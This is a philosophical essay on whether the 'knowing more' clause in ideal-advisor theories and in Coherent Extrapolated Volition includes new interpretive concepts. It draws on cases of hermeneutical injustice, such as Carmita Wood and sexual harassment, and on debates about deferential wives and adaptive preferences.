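# Does "knowing more" include new concepts as well as new facts? Interpretive concepts in ideal-advisor and extrapolated-volition theories

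## What do idealized-advisor theories mean by "knowing more"?

People sometimes want things that would be bad for them, or fail to want things they would enjoy, because they lack information or have it wrong. Many philosophers have therefore tied a person's good to what she would want if she were better informed and reasoned well. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone else has no desire for pineapple because he has never tried it, though he would love the taste. Sobel finds an early model for the approach in John Stuart Mill, who ranked two options by asking which one people prefer when they know both. He counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among its later supporters.

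Idealized-advisor theories usually describe the improved person as "fully informed" or as what she would be "if she knew more", which most naturally suggests that she gains facts. But a person can also lack a concept. Carmita Wood, an employee of Cornell University in the 1970s, had no name for the sexual harassment that drove her from her job. "Sexual harassment" is an interpretive concept, meaning that it groups and explains experiences or conduct so that people can grasp their significance. If a person's idealized version gains such concepts, it may want quite different things for her than if it gains only facts.

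### The actual person and her advisor

These theories all involve an actual person, an idealized version of that person, and a wish that the idealized version has for the actual one. In a review, Norlin (1995) summarizes the view as saying that to ask what is good for me is to ask what my fully informed self, my "Ideal Advisor", would have me pursue.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defended the best-known version, and *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his essays, restates its procedure. We imagine giving an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full factual information. We then ask this idealized person, A+, what he would want A to want. The answer may differ from what A+ wants for himself, because the two are in different positions. Someone who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but he would want his lost and ignorant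 self to look for one.

Brandt omits this step. Murphy (1999) compares Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton and notes that only Railton appeals to desires about what to desire. Brandt asks whether the person's own desires would survive exposure to the relevant information. This is an informed-desire test, which counts only the desires a person would have with full information and sound reasoning. Whether or not a theory uses an advisor, it needs a knowledge clause, which specifies what the improved person knows.

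The knowledge clause matters a good deal because, as Sobel explains, subjectivists about well-being hold that the right sort of desire grounds the truth about what is good for someone and does not merely track it. A doctor's advice, by contrast, is evidence about a patient's health, which does not depend on what the doctor wants. An advisor of Railton's kind has no such independent matter to report on. So if two knowledge clauses lead the advisor to different wishes, what is good for the person also differs between them.

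One proposal about artificial intelligence has the same structure. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggested that a very powerful machine should act on humanity's extrapolated volition. A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want after certain idealizations, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and the machine would act where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, lists the ideal-advisor theories of Railton and John Harsanyi among the idea's closest antecedents in academic philosophy. Yudkowsky's way of combining many people's wishes is new, but he idealizes each person much as those theories do, and his proposal also needs a knowledge clause.

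### Four knowledge clauses

Brandt's clause is the most detailed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed a procedure that he called, somewhat misleadingly, "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes the definition, in which a person confronts a desire with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it", in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or be produced by it. Brandt took the idea from actual therapies but kept only their cognitive part. He ruled out the prestige of the therapist, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation.

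On the definition that Velleman (1988) quotes, the information the person confronts consists of the accepted science of the person's day, factual propositions supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, points out that Brandt thus requires only available information, so his is not quite a full-information account. Brandt also needs a test of relevance, and he chose a causal one. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that on this test information is relevant if and only if it affects the person's desires. If a drinker's craving for oblivion stays the same whatever he reads in a medical journal about his liver, then under this test the medical findings are irrelevant to the rationality of his craving, and the craving counts as rational.

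These provisions give different results when applied to concepts. Under the causal test, the concept of sexual harassment is relevant if learning it would change what a woman wants, provided that a concept counts as information in the first place. The limit to the science of the day is stricter, since a concept that nobody has yet coined can hardly be part of accepted science. The ban on evaluative language may be stricter still, because "harassment" sounds like a reproach. Yet accepted science also includes concepts such as "addiction", and a drinker who had never thought of his habit as an addiction might benefit considerably from learning to do so. Brandt's rules specify which propositions to present and prohibit certain ways of presenting them, but they don't specify the concepts in which the person is to understand them.

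Railton does not limit the advisor's information to what is available. In the formula that Loeb (1995) quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", free of cognitive error and of lapses in instrumental rationality (fitting means to ends). "Circumstances" can be read in two ways. Suppose a supervisor keeps touching an employee against her will. On one reading, sexual harassment is among her circumstances whether or not anyone has the words for it, and an advisor who misses this is not fully informed. On the other, her circumstances are the events, and the concept is something people bring to them. Railton also grants the advisor, A+, unlimited imagination, but this does not settle the matter. A+ can then form any concept, but we still don't know which ones he will form and use.

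Yudkowsky explains "knew more" with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, and in that sense he already wants box B. The example works well because Fred already has the concepts of a box and a diamond and only has to replace one false belief with a true one. For the same reason, it cannot show whether "knew more" covers new concepts. Yudkowsky saw that not every case is like this. He says that a hunter-gatherer who has to specify an AI's code "needs more than knowledge of simple facts". His formula also has the person think faster, become more the person she wishes she were, and grow up farther together with others. Perhaps new concepts come from one of these other changes, but then "knew more" does not supply them.

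Of the four clauses, the one in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* comes closest to limiting "knowing more" to facts. There, increased knowledge means "more veridical knowledge of declarative facts and expected outcomes", alongside a better grasp of arguments and of oneself. "Veridical" means true, and declarative knowledge can be put into sentences, unlike knowing how to ride a bicycle. In the article's example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade because the friend would want it if he knew.

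The same entry does not keep to it, however. In its opening summary, people would know everything the AI knew, which would presumably include whatever concepts the AI used. A later passage concerns someone with circular tastes in pizza, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggestion is to help her by working out what she would ask for if she learned the concept of a preference reversal and was then told about her own circular preferences. This idealization gives her a new concept and then a new fact about herself. If her answer would vary wildly with how the concept was explained, the suggested fallback is something simpler, such as giving her the topping she would pick from all three at once. Arbital also classes "know more" among the terms that seem "complicated and value-laden", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it means only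 adding true sentences.

None of the four wordings settles whether "knowing more" includes new concepts. The examples may have helped to hide the question, because people reasoning about boxes and refrigerators already have every concept they need and lack only a fact.

### Why the information must be free of values

Idealized-advisor theories cannot include what is good for a person among the facts they give her advisor. If the advisor's wishes constitute the person's good, there is no fact about that good for the advisor to learn until she has formed them. Suppose a designer tells the advisor that leaving a certain job would be good for the person. If that statement rests on what the advisor would want, the account is circular. If it rests on some other standard, that standard determines the person's good and the advisor is unnecessary. Brandt excluded evaluative language and the influence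 of the therapist's prestige for this reason. As Sennett reads him, he wanted only facts and logic to act on desire, and each element he excluded could let in value judgements. Piper adds that critics had complained that Rawls's conditions for choosing principles of justice already leaned towards liberal democracy, and that Brandt hoped to escape this complaint with a more neutral starting point.

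Some critics doubt that even factual information has a place here. David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out at length, compares the advisor to a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery before reading the time, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the watch. Enoch concludes that those who idealize desires are tuning an instrument to give answers they already believe in. Sobel replies that the information is meant to give the person an accurate idea of what each option would really be like. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream she likes best does well to cleanse her palate between flavours, and the tester need not know or care which flavour will win. This reply works for ice cream, but it is less clear how it applies when the person has to understand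 her treatment at work, since what that treatment is "really like" may depend on the concepts she brings to it.

The requirement excludes imported values, which are evaluative commitments that come from the design of the idealization and not from the person's own attitudes. It allows facts about values, such as the fact that a woman's colleagues admire endurance or that she herself cares about fairness. Her advisor may care about fairness if she does, but if she doesn't and the designer builds that concern into the advisor, the resulting wish is partly the designer's.

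### Claims, concepts and frames

"Adding knowledge" can mean adding a claim, a concept or a frame. A clerk might work in an office before anyone uses the phrase "sexual harassment". Her supervisor comments on her body and touches her, and when she objects, he moves her to worse shifts.

Suppose someone tells her that he treated four earlier clerks the same way and that three of them resigned. This claim is true or false, she can understand it in words she already has, and it may well change what she wants to do. "Sexual harassment" is a concept, and on its own it asserts nothing. But once she has it, she can class the remarks, the touching and the change of shifts as one kind of conduct, and she can ask whether what happened to her is of that kind. The concept lets her consider claims she could not consider before.

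A frame is a way of organizing known facts that makes some of them central and suggests how to explain and respond to them. The clerk may treat the remarks as central and see the supervisor as a man with bad manners, whom it is sensible to avoid. Or she may treat the change of shifts as central, see a man using his authority to punish a refusal, and consider complaining together with the others. She needs no new fact to move from one frame to the other, and perhaps no new concept either, since she already knew what authority and punishment were. Velleman and Rosati base objections to full-information accounts on differences in how people represent or respond to the same information.

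In practice, the three often occur together. A woman who learns the concept of sexual harassment usually also learns some claims about how common it is, and comes to see the facts of her own case in a new arrangement. But one can occur without another, since someone may know the term well and never think of applying it to her own office.

Brandt and Railton both require vividness, which is a separate requirement. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who knows that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives in expectation, but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means, he would want to donate, even though he would have learned no new facts. So anyone who requires vividness already accepts that having true beliefs is not enough. But this doesn't commit them to including new concepts, because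 this sort of imagination works on what a person can already represent. The clerk might relive every remark and every touch in full detail and still see them as separate embarrassments.

Her case shows why it is hard to complete the knowledge clause: leaving concepts out may leave her unable to understand her own situation, but including them may import values she does not hold. If the clause admits only claims, her advisor knows the date of every incident, the names of the earlier clerks and the likely result of every course of action. The advisor may still wish only that she grow a thicker skin, because the advisor, like her, cannot grasp what kind of thing is happening. If the clause also admits the concept of harassment, it adds a term that most people use to condemn what it describes. Unless the clerk already objected to such conduct as a wrong, the advisor's new indignation may come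 from whoever chose the concept. A designer with other sympathies could have supplied "insubordination" or "immodesty", which would also have grouped the facts and suggested a response.

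## What does a person gain when she gains an interpretive concept?

Carmita Wood worked for eight years as an administrator in Cornell's nuclear physics department. One of the professors regularly jiggled his crotch near her desk and touched her breasts, as if by accident, when he reached for papers. The strain made her ill. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and eventually left. She had to explain why she left when she claimed unemployment insurance. She gave "personal reasons", and the claim failed.

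In 1975 she took her story to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist discussion group. Susan Brownmiller, whose memoir of the women's movement is the source for most later retellings, reports that every woman in the group had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it, and someone suggested "sexual harassment" when they needed a name for the experience to put in the advertisement.

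Miranda Fricker took the case from Brownmiller for her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where it is a leading example of what she calls hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, breaks Fricker's account into three conditions: someone's experience is unintelligible to her or to others; the people around her do not share the concepts that would make it intelligible, a lack called a hermeneutical gap; and they lack these concepts because her social group has had less than a fair part in shaping the common stock. Fricker contrasts Wood with a patient whose illness medicine has not yet identified. According to Romdenh-Romluc (2016), in *Hermeneutical injustice*, she regards the patient as badly harmed but merely unlucky, since no inequality of power produced the gap. This difference hardly matters for a knowledge clause, because both people lack a concept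 that bears on what they should want.

Fricker's other well-known case is postpartum depression. After Wendy Sanford had a child in the 1960s, she was low, irritable and despairing. She blamed herself, and so did her husband. Then she went to a women's meeting where postpartum depression came up. She told Brownmiller that within forty-five minutes she realized the trouble "wasn't my personal deficiency". She attributed it to physiological causes combined with isolation.

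Both women got their concepts through consciousness raising, a practice of the women's movement in which small groups met and compared experiences that each woman had often taken to be hers alone. Wood told her group her story, the others recognized it from their own working lives, and they agreed to act in public. Only after that did they look for a name, so they had seen that their experiences were of one kind before they had a term for it. They then pressed for the term to enter the general vocabulary. Sanford's meeting may have been different. Falbo dates it before the concept emerged, but in Romdenh-Romluc's account Sanford learned about postnatal depression there, which sounds much more like being told a fact by someone who knows it.

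### What facts could have supplied

How much of this could someone have given the two women just by telling them facts, meaning true statements in words they already had?

The word itself matters less than it may seem. "Sexual harassment" joins two words that Wood already knew, and anyone could have explained it to her in a sentence, roughly as unwelcome sexual attention at work from someone who could make her suffer for refusing it. That people call such conduct by this name is an ordinary fact. In 1974 hardly anyone did, and if Wood alone had known the phrase, it would not have helped her much with the claims investigator. Fricker finds a fictional example of this position in Joe, from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. He knows that a religious fanatic is stalking him and could explain it to almost anybody, but the police cannot make sense of it and have no box for it on their form. A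 shared word helps people communicate, but an advisor who only has to form a wish doesn't need one.

In both cases, much of what the women gained seems to have come from facts about how common their experience was. A woman who believes that she alone feels despair after giving birth has some reason to look for the fault in herself, and she loses much of that reason when she hears that many new mothers feel the same. Any full-information account would give her this fact without a new concept. But nobody can say how common something is without deciding what to count. Wood's advisor might know of every unwanted touch, clumsy compliment and happy romance in every office and still have to sort them. The women in Farley's group, however, did this sorting without a term to guide them, so the facts can be useful before anyone has named what they have in common.

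Philosophers also say that concepts make new thoughts possible. This could mean that Wood could not have had the thought "he is sexually harassing me" in any form before 1975, or only that she would have needed a description of twenty words or so to have it. Since the label was a compound of familiar words, the weaker reading fits her case better. Even on that reading, an actual person gains a lot. With a single term, she can ask how often the thing happens, whether it is legal, who ought to stop it and whether her sister's case was another example. Few people would get through such questions while keeping the long description in mind. But Railton's A+ has unlimited powers of thought, so he doesn't need abbreviations. Whether a long enough description can replace any interpretive concept is a further question. If it can, the only thing left open about A+ is which groupings of the facts he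 will use.

Concepts also bring inferences and explanations. Romdenh-Romluc points out that "postpartum depression" places the feelings it labels in a larger scheme, which makes some responses appropriate and others not. If the feelings belong to a known medical condition, it makes sense for the woman to get medical help and for her family to support her. Most of these inferences rest on causal claims, and causal claims are facts. Someone could have told Sanford, without using a diagnosis, that bodily changes after a birth and long days alone with a baby can both cause despair, and that doctors can help.

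Wood's case is more complicated because several explanations of the professor's behaviour could have been true together. Perhaps he was attracted to her, had coarse manners, and worked among men who found such behaviour funny. He was also a professor, and she was an administrator who needed her job. Someone who learns the concept of sexual harassment learns to treat his position over her as central and the rest as detail. She gains this frame along with the concept, and, as in the clerk's case, more facts would not have given it to her.

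Some of the inferences that people now draw from the concept of sexual harassment were not available in 1975, even to someone who had the concept. Falbo stresses that concepts have a productive function as well as an interpretive one, since people use them to assign roles and set expectations of one another. When legislators adopted the concept of sexual harassment, Romdenh-Romluc notes, they helped to spread the view that such behaviour is wrong. An employee today can reason from "this is sexual harassment" to the conclusion that she may have a claim against her employer. Wood could not have reached that conclusion however much she knew, because the law did not yet recognize such a claim. This part of the gain was a change in the world. An advisor who was the only person with the concept would get none of it, though he might well want Wood to help bring the change about.

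The change in whom a person blames probably has the greatest effect on what she wants. For Sanford, this change partly corrected a mistake, since she had taken her trouble for a personal defect. But the facts do not compel the change. A stern husband could accept every word about physiology and isolation and still think a better mother would have pulled herself together. *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice*, an essay on the website Psychiatry at the Margins, imagines a society that can understand addiction only in moral or religious terms because it has no medical concept of it. The essay also warns that the medical framework has gained tremendous social power, which has its own dangers. So a person who moves from blame to diagnosis has not simply moved from ignorance to knowledge. The diagnosis may also leave some of her experience unclear. The University of Birmingham's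 *Hermeneutical injustice and the depths of depression* suggests that the difficulty depressed people have in making sense of their experience is more complex than a focus on social structures allows.

Brownmiller describes Wood as ashamed and embarrassed in front of the claims investigator. To hold the professor responsible, Wood had to judge that he had wronged her, and no number of value-free facts includes that judgement. But she may have needed little help to reach it. On Fricker's account, she already found the treatment demeaning, and a person who feels demeaned objects to something, even if she can't yet say what. So it is unclear whether the concept gave Wood a new judgement or only clarified what an existing one was about. Romdenh-Romluc thinks the concepts people need for such experiences are always partly evaluative. If so, giving someone any such concept risks importing values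 too.

Romdenh-Romluc adds that postpartum depression feels different when guilt accompanies it. An advisor who wants to know what Sanford's life would be like therefore has to know which concepts she will have. Which concepts she has is an ordinary fact about her, and it gives the advisor a reason to want her to learn the concept of postpartum depression, whatever concepts he prefers to use himself.

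Unlimited facts would thus have given the two women most of what they gained. But facts alone would not have settled how to group them or which explanation to put first, and in Wood's case they would not have included the judgement that someone had wronged her. The remainder is fairly small, but it bears directly on whether her advisor wants her to complain or to become less sensitive to such treatment.

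Fricker also separates missing concepts from missing facts, though one of her examples shows how hard the line is to draw. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), she discusses the British war films of the post-war years, which left out the Black soldiers from Africa and the Caribbean. She says that white Britons who forgot these soldiers were ignorant because of their beliefs and evidence, not because they lacked a concept. She sees the reception of Caribbean immigrants after 1948 differently. White Britons thought in terms of accepting or rejecting the newcomers, who considered themselves citizens already and did not think that acceptance was Britain's to grant. Fricker suggests that the concept of a black British citizen had not yet taken hold among white people. But they had the words "black", "British" and "citizen", and they could have looked up the law. They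 did not start from citizenship when they thought about the new arrivals, which looks more like lacking a frame than lacking a concept.

### Whether Wood already understood

All of this assumes that Wood did not properly understand what was happening to her, which Rebecca Mason disputes. In *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011), she argues that Fricker describes the concepts of dominant groups as if they were everyone's. Other groups may have good interpretations of experiences that the dominant vocabulary has no words for. They can be silenced without being confused, and it is the powerful who are ignorant, for which Mason blames them. Romdenh-Romluc reports that Mason thinks this was true of Wood, who understood the wrongs done to her but had difficulty getting anyone with authority to understand them too.

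Fricker replies that her account always had room for such people. She places the cases on a scale, with Wood at one end, unable to make full sense of her experience even to herself, and Joe at the other, understood by nearly everyone except the police. Communities with sophisticated interpretations that outsiders do not share fall in between. One of her examples comes from the novelist Alice Walker, who grew up under segregation in the American South and recalled that her parents taught their children to see white people as "very stunted", and talked about them as though they were the weather. The family understood its situation well and had no wish to explain it to white people. It also did not need a new term, since "stunted" and "weather" are old words. Fricker had made a similar allowance in 2013, granting that a person may be able to explain her experience to her own community and still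 fail to explain it to the institutions that matter (quoted in Bartlett 2022, *Children and Marginalization*).

Fricker still maintains that Wood remained confused because the concepts she needed did not exist. She says Wood found the professor's behaviour upsetting, intimidating and demeaning, but was somehow aware that these descriptions did not capture it.

*Speak No Evil* (2022) describes the debate between Fricker and her critics as largely verbal, which seems right when they are arguing over which cases to call "hermeneutical injustice". But what Wood understood is a substantive question, and the answer matters to idealized-advisor theories. If Mason is right, Wood's wishes already reflected a sound view of her treatment, so giving her advisor the concept would change little, and the claims investigator was the one who needed it. If Fricker is right, an advisor limited to Wood's concepts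 would share her confusion.

The evidence fits both readings. Brownmiller writes that Wood was "at a loss to describe the hateful episodes", which fits a woman who cannot classify what happened as well as it fits one who would rather not describe it to an official. Wood's conduct suggests that she understood a good deal. She tried to get away from the man, gave up a job of eight years because of him, and then told the story to other women in a way they recognized at once. But someone can know that she must get away from a situation without knowing what is wrong with it. It seems most likely that Wood partly understood, and Fricker comes close to granting this when she describes her as aware that the available words were inadequate.

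Later work has moved in the same direction. In *Speaking Silences*, Lobo (2022) argues that people can resist the dominant interpretation even where no group has an alternative concept, which even Fricker's critics treat as a true gap. In *What Are Hermeneutical Resources?*, Ferguson observes that writers usually treat a gap as a missing word or concept, with Wood as the standard example, and questions whether people interpret themselves only with words and concepts. If Lobo and Ferguson are right, a person's existing reactions carry some understanding that she cannot yet put into words. An advisor who had her reactions as well as her facts could draw on more understanding than the clerk's advisor, who knew every date but could only recommend endurance.

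Mason's argument also shows that it matters who lacks the concept. *Toward an Agential Conception of Hermeneutical Injustice*, an article on domestic violence, discusses abusers who deliberately isolate their victims and so keep them from the concepts they need to recognize the abuse. Everyone else may know what domestic violence is. Because the concept already exists, even Brandt's clause, which is limited to the accepted science of the day, could probably supply it to such a victim. The clause could not have helped Wood in this way in 1974, because the concept she needed did not yet exist.

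### When a distorting concept is already in use

Falbo objects that a person, or a whole society, can have the right concept and still fail to use it. Her main example is the case of Brock Turner, a Stanford swimmer convicted of sexually assaulting Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Miller knew what had happened to her, and everyone who heard the accusation of rape understood it. Yet Turner's father wrote to the judge about his son's sporting and academic record, and a friend wrote that Turner was "not a monster". The judge sentenced Turner to six months in jail, of which he served three.

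Falbo thinks that another concept, "golden boy", got in the way. She follows the philosopher Kate Manne in setting out the reasoning: golden boys are not rapists, this man is a golden boy, so he is not a rapist. Falbo compares this to knowing what a fruit is but never thinking of an avocado as one, because avocados are savoury and fruit is supposed to be sweet. She calls this kind of injustice "positive" because it comes from a distorting concept rather than from a gap, and she calls injustice that comes from a gap "negative". She still wants people to fill gaps, but she thinks it at least as important to dislodge distorting concepts, and she expects social movements to do this better than attempts to correct one person or one concept at a time. *'Just The Facts'*, a later paper on ideology, builds on her argument and describes how shared concepts can distort the tools that marginalized people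 need.

Fricker's distinction between concepts and beliefs suggests an answer, although she drew it before Falbo wrote. She describes a racist who has every relevant concept but lacks the discipline to apply them responsibly. One could say the same of the people who excused Turner, since they relied on a false generalization and disregarded strong evidence. This may oversimplify what goes wrong in a courtroom, because Falbo's point is that the stereotype keeps the evidence from having its normal effect. The account is more convincing for an idealized person, because someone with full information and sound reasoning would give up the false belief that "golden boys are not rapists."

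Other distorting concepts are harder to get rid of in this way. Fricker had already discussed one, as Falbo acknowledges, using Edmund White's semi-autobiographical novel *A Boy's Own Story*. Its narrator grows up gay in 1950s America, thinks of homosexuality as a sickness, and wants to love men and be loved by them without being "a homosexual". Suppose his advisor knows everything about his feelings, his health and his neighbours' attitudes, but still interprets it all through the concept of homosexuality as a sickness. The advisor may well want him cured. Perhaps the facts would show that concept to be false, if concepts can be false. If they wouldn't, adding a better concept would help only if the advisor also stopped using the old one.

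Something similar may be true of Wood. Falbo remarks that neither flirting nor office humour drove Wood out, though these were presumably the descriptions that people around her had ready. Falbo also grants that distorting images can help keep a gap open, and that a single case may involve both kinds of injustice. If Wood saw the professor's behaviour as flirting that she was too stiff to enjoy, she had to stop seeing it that way to see it as harassment. Adding a concept can also do damage. A college that introduced "nonconsensual sex" as an offence separate from rape would give its students one more concept and probably a worse understanding of rape.

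"Knowing more" is an awkward description of what these people need, because a person can correct all her false beliefs, learn any number of new concepts, and still interpret what happens to her using her old concepts. The phrase easily covers replacing a false belief with a true one, as when Yudkowsky's Fred learns which box holds the diamond.

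## Can facts alone correct desires formed under oppression?

Carmita Wood already objected to what the professor did, so a new concept could at most clarify her objection. Other people want the arrangement that oppresses them. A wife may wish to obey her husband, and a labourer may accept miserable pay as what she is due. Philosophers call desires that people form by adjusting to unjust circumstances deformed desires or adaptive preferences. If the wife would still want to obey once she had all the facts, a theory that adds only facts implies that obedience is good for her.

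Jon Elster modelled the process on the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and so stops wanting them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) retells it, the fox comes to believe that the grapes are sour, and one taste would correct him. But we can also imagine that his palate changes and he no longer cares for grapes, however sweet, in which case he has no false belief to correct. How far facts can help people who live under oppression depends on whether their desires rest on false beliefs or on changed tastes.

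### Superson's added condition

The philosopher Anita Superson thinks facts are not enough. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), she starts from the formal theory of rational choice, on which it is rational to do what satisfies one's desires. This theory takes desires as given, so it provides no grounds for criticizing a slavish one. Informed-desire tests are stricter, because they discount desires that a person has only through ignorance or psychosis. Superson argues that slavish desires can pass these tests too, since a woman may have her facts right, be sane and still want to serve. She therefore adds a condition, inspired by Kant, that the agent must appreciate her own equal worth. For an agent who does, Superson argues, the features that make a desire deformed also make it irrational to adopt.

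The encyclopedia entry, which Superson also wrote, lists three such features. People form deformed desires in response to unjust social conditions. Satisfying these desires mainly benefits the people whom those conditions favour. And the desires typically involve deception about what the person truly wants or what would be good for her. Full information ought to remove the deception. An advisor can also learn, as plain facts, that the desire came from a society that ranks women below men and that men gain most when she satisfies it. But she needs some reason to object to these facts. A woman who considers herself anyone's equal has such a reason, while a woman who believes that wives exist to serve may take both facts as evidence that society is arranged as it should be.

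Superson's added condition is evaluative, because someone could accept every finding about strength, intelligence and earnings and still deny equal worth. If a designer gives a belief in equal worth to the advisor of a woman who doesn't hold it, he adds a value, though perhaps a correct one. This does not make the theory circular, as telling the advisor what is good for the woman would, because having equal worth is different from being well off. But it makes the woman's good depend partly on a moral claim she rejects, which is hard to reconcile with the subjectivist idea that her own attitudes determine her good.

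A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts, could reply that equal worth is another fact a fully informed person would know. "Full information" would then cover far more than Brandt's accepted science or the location of Fred's diamond. We would also have to decide which moral claims are facts before we could say what anyone's advisor knows.

### The deferential wife

Much of this debate concerns the Deferential Wife, a character Thomas Hill invented in 1973. In the description Garnett quotes in *Ghost-Written Lives*, she buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. When he wants a better job in another city, she moves willingly and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form her own interests, and ranks any she does form below his. She is happy and proud to live like this.

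Among other facts, an advisor could tell her that her husband is no better than she is at choosing cities, friends or furniture, and that women in general judge as well as men. These facts would matter if she deferred to him as a patient defers to a doctor. But Garnett distinguishes deference to experts from practical deference, a disposition to treat another person's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are for. She moves to a new city because he wants to move, and she would still have that reason if she knew the city was a poor choice.

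She could also learn about her alternatives, perhaps that she could earn a good living, that a divorce would leave her comfortable, and that many couples who decide things together are happy. But Garnett stipulates that she is not acting under threat, does not fear a ruinous divorce and is not making the best of bad options. Hill had already specified that she does not serve her husband as a means to happiness, or in exchange for his deference on other matters. So she could learn that another kind of marriage could make her happier, but she does not treat such facts as decisive.

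She might also learn that her wish comes from her parents training her to serve, and that if they had raised her as they raised her brother, she would probably want what he wants. This might shake her if she had thought her outlook was natural to women. But nearly everyone acquires their deepest values through upbringing, and Garnett points out that the history of her deference need not set it apart from other values. A woman whose parents raised her to believe in equality would not give up that belief on learning where it came from.

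Hill's own diagnosis was that she misunderstands her moral rights, including how a person can waive or forfeit them. A misunderstanding of legal rights would be easier to correct. Hill (2012) recalls in *Self-respect reconsidered* that he allowed for two kinds of servility. A servile person may be unaware of her status as an equal, or she may value that status too little. Even complete knowledge of moral truths would not cure the second kind. This may be why Superson requires the agent to appreciate her equal worth, which sounds like more than believing in it.

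Whether facts can correct a wife's wish to defer therefore depends largely on why she thinks she should. *The Ideology of Wifely Submission* (2021) quotes one possible reason from Beverly LaHaye, an American evangelical writer, who holds that a husband's authority is "not dependent on superior intelligence, virtue nor physical prowess, but assigned by God". No discovery about women's abilities bears on this view. But it is either true or false that God assigned the authority, and Railton's advisor, who has full factual information, would presumably know which. Brandt's clause, limited to accepted science and public evidence, may leave the question open. If God did not assign the authority, a wife who holds LaHaye's view could lose her wish to obey under Railton's test but keep it under Brandt's. A wife who just thinks that serving is what wives are for makes no claim about God, and neither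 test obviously corrects her.

Full information could even make her better at deferring, since she would know which shirt her husband would like. In Railton's procedure, her idealized self considers what she would want her actual self to want, and her answer may be "whatever he wants".

It therefore seems that a person could know every value-free fact, reason well and still wish to defer. But this result is weaker than it looks, because Hill and Garnett reach it by removing, one at a time, the grounds for deference that facts could undermine, and Garnett calls his own stipulations unrealistic. Informed-desire tests also depend partly on psychology, since they concern what a person would actually want after learning the truth. Even if the facts gave the wife no reason to stop deferring, repeatedly picturing them vividly might gradually remove her desire to defer. Brandt would then count the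 desire as irrational. Superson is right that the tests are not guaranteed to remove slavish desires, but they might still remove many.

Kristin Luker's study of women who took risks with contraception, which Superson describes in *Feminist Ethics*, provides a little evidence about real people. Some of the women accepted the norms that it is improper for a woman to plan for sex and that "real women" get pregnant and bear children. The philosopher Natalie Stoljar notes that these women did weigh the benefits and drawbacks of contraception. Someone who thinks that planning for sex is shameful will count the shame as a drawback, and better information about the chance of pregnancy won't change that. But nobody gave the women full information, let alone repeatedly and vividly, so the study only shows that ordinary deliberation can leave such norms unchanged. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869,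 reprinted by the Modern History Sourcebook), John Stuart Mill wrote that while the feeling behind an old custom remains, it keeps producing new arguments to replace those that have failed. He had defenders of male authority in mind, but a proud and deferential wife might well keep finding new arguments too.

### Whether informed-desire theories hide their values

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), argues that informed-desire theories rely on unstated moral norms. One of her examples is Jayamma, an Indian woman who works for low pay in poor conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum holds that Jayamma thinks this is her lot in life and lacks a conception of herself as a person with rights that others can violate. If so, learning facts about wages and labour laws would not give her that conception.

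The causes that feminist philosophers give for deformed desires help to explain how moral norms could enter a theory of informed desire unnoticed. They include false or missing information and a lack of reflection, which a theorist can correct without taking a moral position. But they also include unequal education, manipulation, fear and a lack of options. If a theorist discounts desires that grew out of unequal schooling, he has to decide which inequalities disqualify a desire, because everyone's desires grew out of some inequality. He can hardly decide this without a view about which inequalities are unjust. If he then describes the result as what people want when they are "properly informed", he conceals its dependence on that view.

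Nussbaum's objection succeeds against anyone who wants a value-free test that also guarantees that servility is bad for the servile. It is weaker against someone who accepts whatever result the test gives. Brandt seems closer to this second position, since he called his procedure "value-free reflection" (quoted in Velleman). If so, he would have to accept that some women's good may include obeying their husbands. Superson avoids both difficulties by stating her moral condition openly, but she gives up neutrality.

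### How much the facts might change

Defenders of a facts-only clause can say that few actual wives are much like Hill's, and that much real subordination rests on empirical mistakes. Superson gives the example of a girl who wants to become a doctor but comes to prefer nursing after hearing that women lack the stamina and intellect for medicine and that girls are bad at science. Her new preference rests at least partly on falsehoods, and an advisor who knew the truth might well want her to apply to medical school. Even LaHaye, who appeals to divine authority, also claims that women are more "easily deceived" than men, and that families and communities suffer when women take over men's roles. These are claims about how people behave, so evidence can count against them.

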